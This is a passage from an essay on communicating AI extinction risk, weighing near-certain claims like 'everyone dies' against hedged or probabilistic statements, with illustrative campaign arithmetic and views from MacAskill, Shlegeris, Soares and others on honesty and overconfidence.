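The number of people persuaded also doesn't measure how many of them will act. Duleba thinks only the full message will move people to act on the scale required. If people persuaded by the categorical campaign are at least 18% more likely to act than those persuaded by the hedged one, the categorical campaign produces more action even when it is sure to seem refuted, because 51 × 1.18 is just over 60.

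MacAskill worries about the opposite effect. People who hear that only a worldwide ban can save them, and who think such a ban will never happen, may decide that working on the problem is pointless. He says apocalyptic messages about climate change have already had this effect on some people. If despair makes the people persuaded by the categorical campaign 20% less likely to act, that campaign does worse even if nobody thinks it has been refuted, because 72 × 0.8 is 57.6, which is less than 58.

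### Errors that damage other people's reputations

Opponents of categorical claims often point to past predictions that failed. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel grants that there are good reasons to give Yudkowsky's estimates weight, since Yudkowsky developed many of the original arguments and has probably thought about them longer than anyone. But Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career.

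Collier (2025) gives another example in *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but AI systems spent years in that range. Yudkowsky replied that the book's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Collier disagreed. She later wrote in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the case was "maybe plausible" without a jump, but that she couldn't see how it could be certain.

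The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". But a speaker's poor record counts more heavily against a claim of near certainty than against a claim that the danger is serious, because accepting near certainty requires more trust in the speaker's judgement.

Other people working on AI safety may also lose credibility when a prominent speaker seems overconfident. MacAskill describes talking to someone who took the risk from AI very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. This person believed "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, thought that was foolish, and was annoyed to keep hearing about it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's article in Time was a big factor.

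The story is a single anecdote, and its explanation is a guess. The potential donor also objected to a policy, not to an error or a tone of certainty. But the story shows how a listener can attribute one speaker's position to a whole field.

Two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have similar concerns. In a comment on Raemon's post, Ryan Greenblatt told Soares he was unsure whether making Soares and Yudkowsky more prominent as representatives of the movement would help or harm it. Buck Shlegeris thinks the two sometimes seem like blowhards to machine-learning researchers, though he recommends their book to lay readers in his own review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He adds that it matters whom they would displace. One commenter answered that nobody Shlegeris would prefer seemed willing to write such a book, and that the success of this one would create demand for books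 by people who disagree with it.

To include these effects in the campaign example, suppose three other groups run hedged campaigns, and each loses five supporters in the second period if the public thinks the categorical campaign has been refuted. If we count all four groups' supporters, the categorical campaign is worthwhile only if the chance of perceived refutation is below 33%. If the group running it counts only its own supporters, it will still accept any chance up to 57%, because the other groups' losses don't affect its total.

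The other groups may benefit too. If the attention brings each of them two more supporters in the first period, the threshold for the whole movement rises to 50%.

### What an honest speaker can say

These totals don't show whether a speaker is being honest. The campaign would persuade the same 36 people whether its organisers believed the risk was 99% or 20%, but if they believed it was 20%, they would be deceiving those people. MacAskill accepts this limit on his own argument, saying the danger of causing despair doesn't justify misleading people about one's views.

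Hedging can mislead when the speaker is nearly certain. In a 2022 post that was ostensibly an April Fools' Day joke, Yudkowsky wrote that it was "obvious" that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI want what its makers intend (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). If Yudkowsky believes this, saying that superintelligence "might" be dangerous would misstate his view. Raemon uses the same reasoning to reject the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerated in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, since their other writing shows that they believe it.

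The title still goes slightly further than their stated view. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that they did not mean it to express "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a miracle cure is technically possible. They say there is a "very high probability" that AI will kill people's loved ones if governments don't intervene.

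The comparison is partly right. People who shout about poison are not lying, because everyone understands the shorthand. But the friend knows that the poison has killed people before, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. A reader who sees only the title can't tell how much doubt it leaves out.

"Everyone dies" is also shorthand for a range of outcomes. Soares told Greenblatt that he counts some strange futures as death, such as an AI altering humans as drastically as people altered wolves to make dogs, or selling digital copies of humans to aliens. He thought that mentioning these exceptions would only confuse a general audience. Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill most people, but puts the chance that it would kill literally everyone at about 30%. Both regard a takeover as a disaster, so their views are closer than their wording suggests.

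Shlegeris has a more serious objection. He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if built with current techniques in a world like today's. Concluding that everyone will die if anyone ever builds it also requires assuming that nothing researchers learn in the meantime will change the outcome. Shlegeris rejects this assumption and says that the book hardly discusses it, yet often states the conclusion without limiting it to current techniques and a world like today's. If a speaker is 95% sure of the first claim and, given that, 60% sure of the assumption, the argument supports only 57% confidence in the conclusion.

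Raemon answers that "anything remotely like current techniques" sets a high bar that the usual rate of progress in understanding AI would not meet. But he agrees that people can reasonably disagree about how different the techniques would have to be.

An audience also needs to know that experts disagree. MacAskill gives a range of 1% to 40% for the risk of an AI takeover, and Kraus argues that the book's case depends on unsettled questions. A flat statement such as "everyone dies" hides this disagreement, especially since people seem to give more credit to "it is certain" than to "I am certain". A speaker who is 99% sure can avoid this by saying so and adding that many experts think the risk is much lower.

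Vague language can mislead just as badly. MacAskill's review called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger later admitted that he had thought this might be a polite way of describing a risk of 1 in 10,000. On a podcast, MacAskill had put the risk at 1% to 10%, which is at least 100 times higher. Shlegeris considered Bensinger's summary of the review unfair, but MacAskill conceded that readers who didn't know his other work could have missed how worried he was. Bensinger is a professional in the field, so lay readers could make the same mistake.

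A sincere claim can still be overconfident. Nanda thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are unreasonably confident but acted reasonably given what they believe. Honest speakers must describe their views accurately, and listeners are then entitled to ask for the evidence.

### A firm claim with a probability in it

A speaker can also state a probability firmly, explain where it comes from, and make a firm demand. For example, a campaigner could say, "There is at least a one in five chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody knows how to control it, and no company should be allowed to build it until that changes." The campaigner would sound confident while still acknowledging that people might survive.

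Both allies and critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested versions of this. Raemon quotes a post in which Soares found it strange that people would say their technology had a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if someone stopped them. Bensinger compares the situation to a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, which nobody would let their family board if they had a choice. Shlegeris would support a statement that humanity's survival is unclear, that the reasons for hope all have gaps, and that the public should demand an extremely low probability of extinction from AI developers.

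Which demand makes sense, though, depends on how much each policy would reduce the risk and how likely governments are to adopt it, as well as on the probability of catastrophe. MacAskill's range goes up to 40%, but he does not call for an immediate halt. He favours pursuing many measures at once, including ways to slow AI development later.

Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 20%. A worldwide halt would reduce it to 5%, but a campaign for one has a 10% chance of success. Ordinary safety rules would reduce it to 16%, and a campaign for them has an 80% chance. On average, the campaign for a halt reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points and the campaign for safety rules reduces it by 3.2, so the campaign for safety rules is better.

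If the risk is instead 98%, a halt would still reduce it to 5%, but safety rules would reduce it only to 97%. With the same chances of success, the campaign for a halt would lower the risk by an expected 9.3 points and the campaign for rules by 0.8. Near certainty therefore supports MIRI's argument that nothing less than a halt will work, as well as attracting attention. A speaker who says 20% and still demands a halt has to give another reason for thinking that weaker measures are inadequate.

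Yudkowsky dislikes exchanging probabilities of doom. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his argument that the probability should depend on what people do about the risk, and that two people with the same figure may have completely different ideas of what will happen. He adds that the figures are rough and that most people have never practised putting probabilities on their beliefs. He also thinks people use the number like a star sign, to show what kind of person they are. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

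That question has problems too. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 50%, 10% or 1%. One found it odd to reject such estimates while holding such strong opinions about the outcome. The post recommends giving a range when a single number would be too precise, and separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. A campaigner who followed this advice would have to say more than "one in five", but would be harder to misunderstand.

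The biggest practical doubt about this approach is that some listeners will hear a 20% risk of extinction as an 80% chance that everything will be fine. The demand can help correct that impression, since people don't usually call for a ban on something they consider safe. Speakers who think the risk is about 20% often leave the demand out. Soares complained that such people were quicker to call him overconfident than to say the present situation was too dangerous. Drake Thomas, commenting on Raemon's post, replied that people who already agree about the danger naturally spend their time on their disagreements, but he accepted the complaint for writing meant for the general public.
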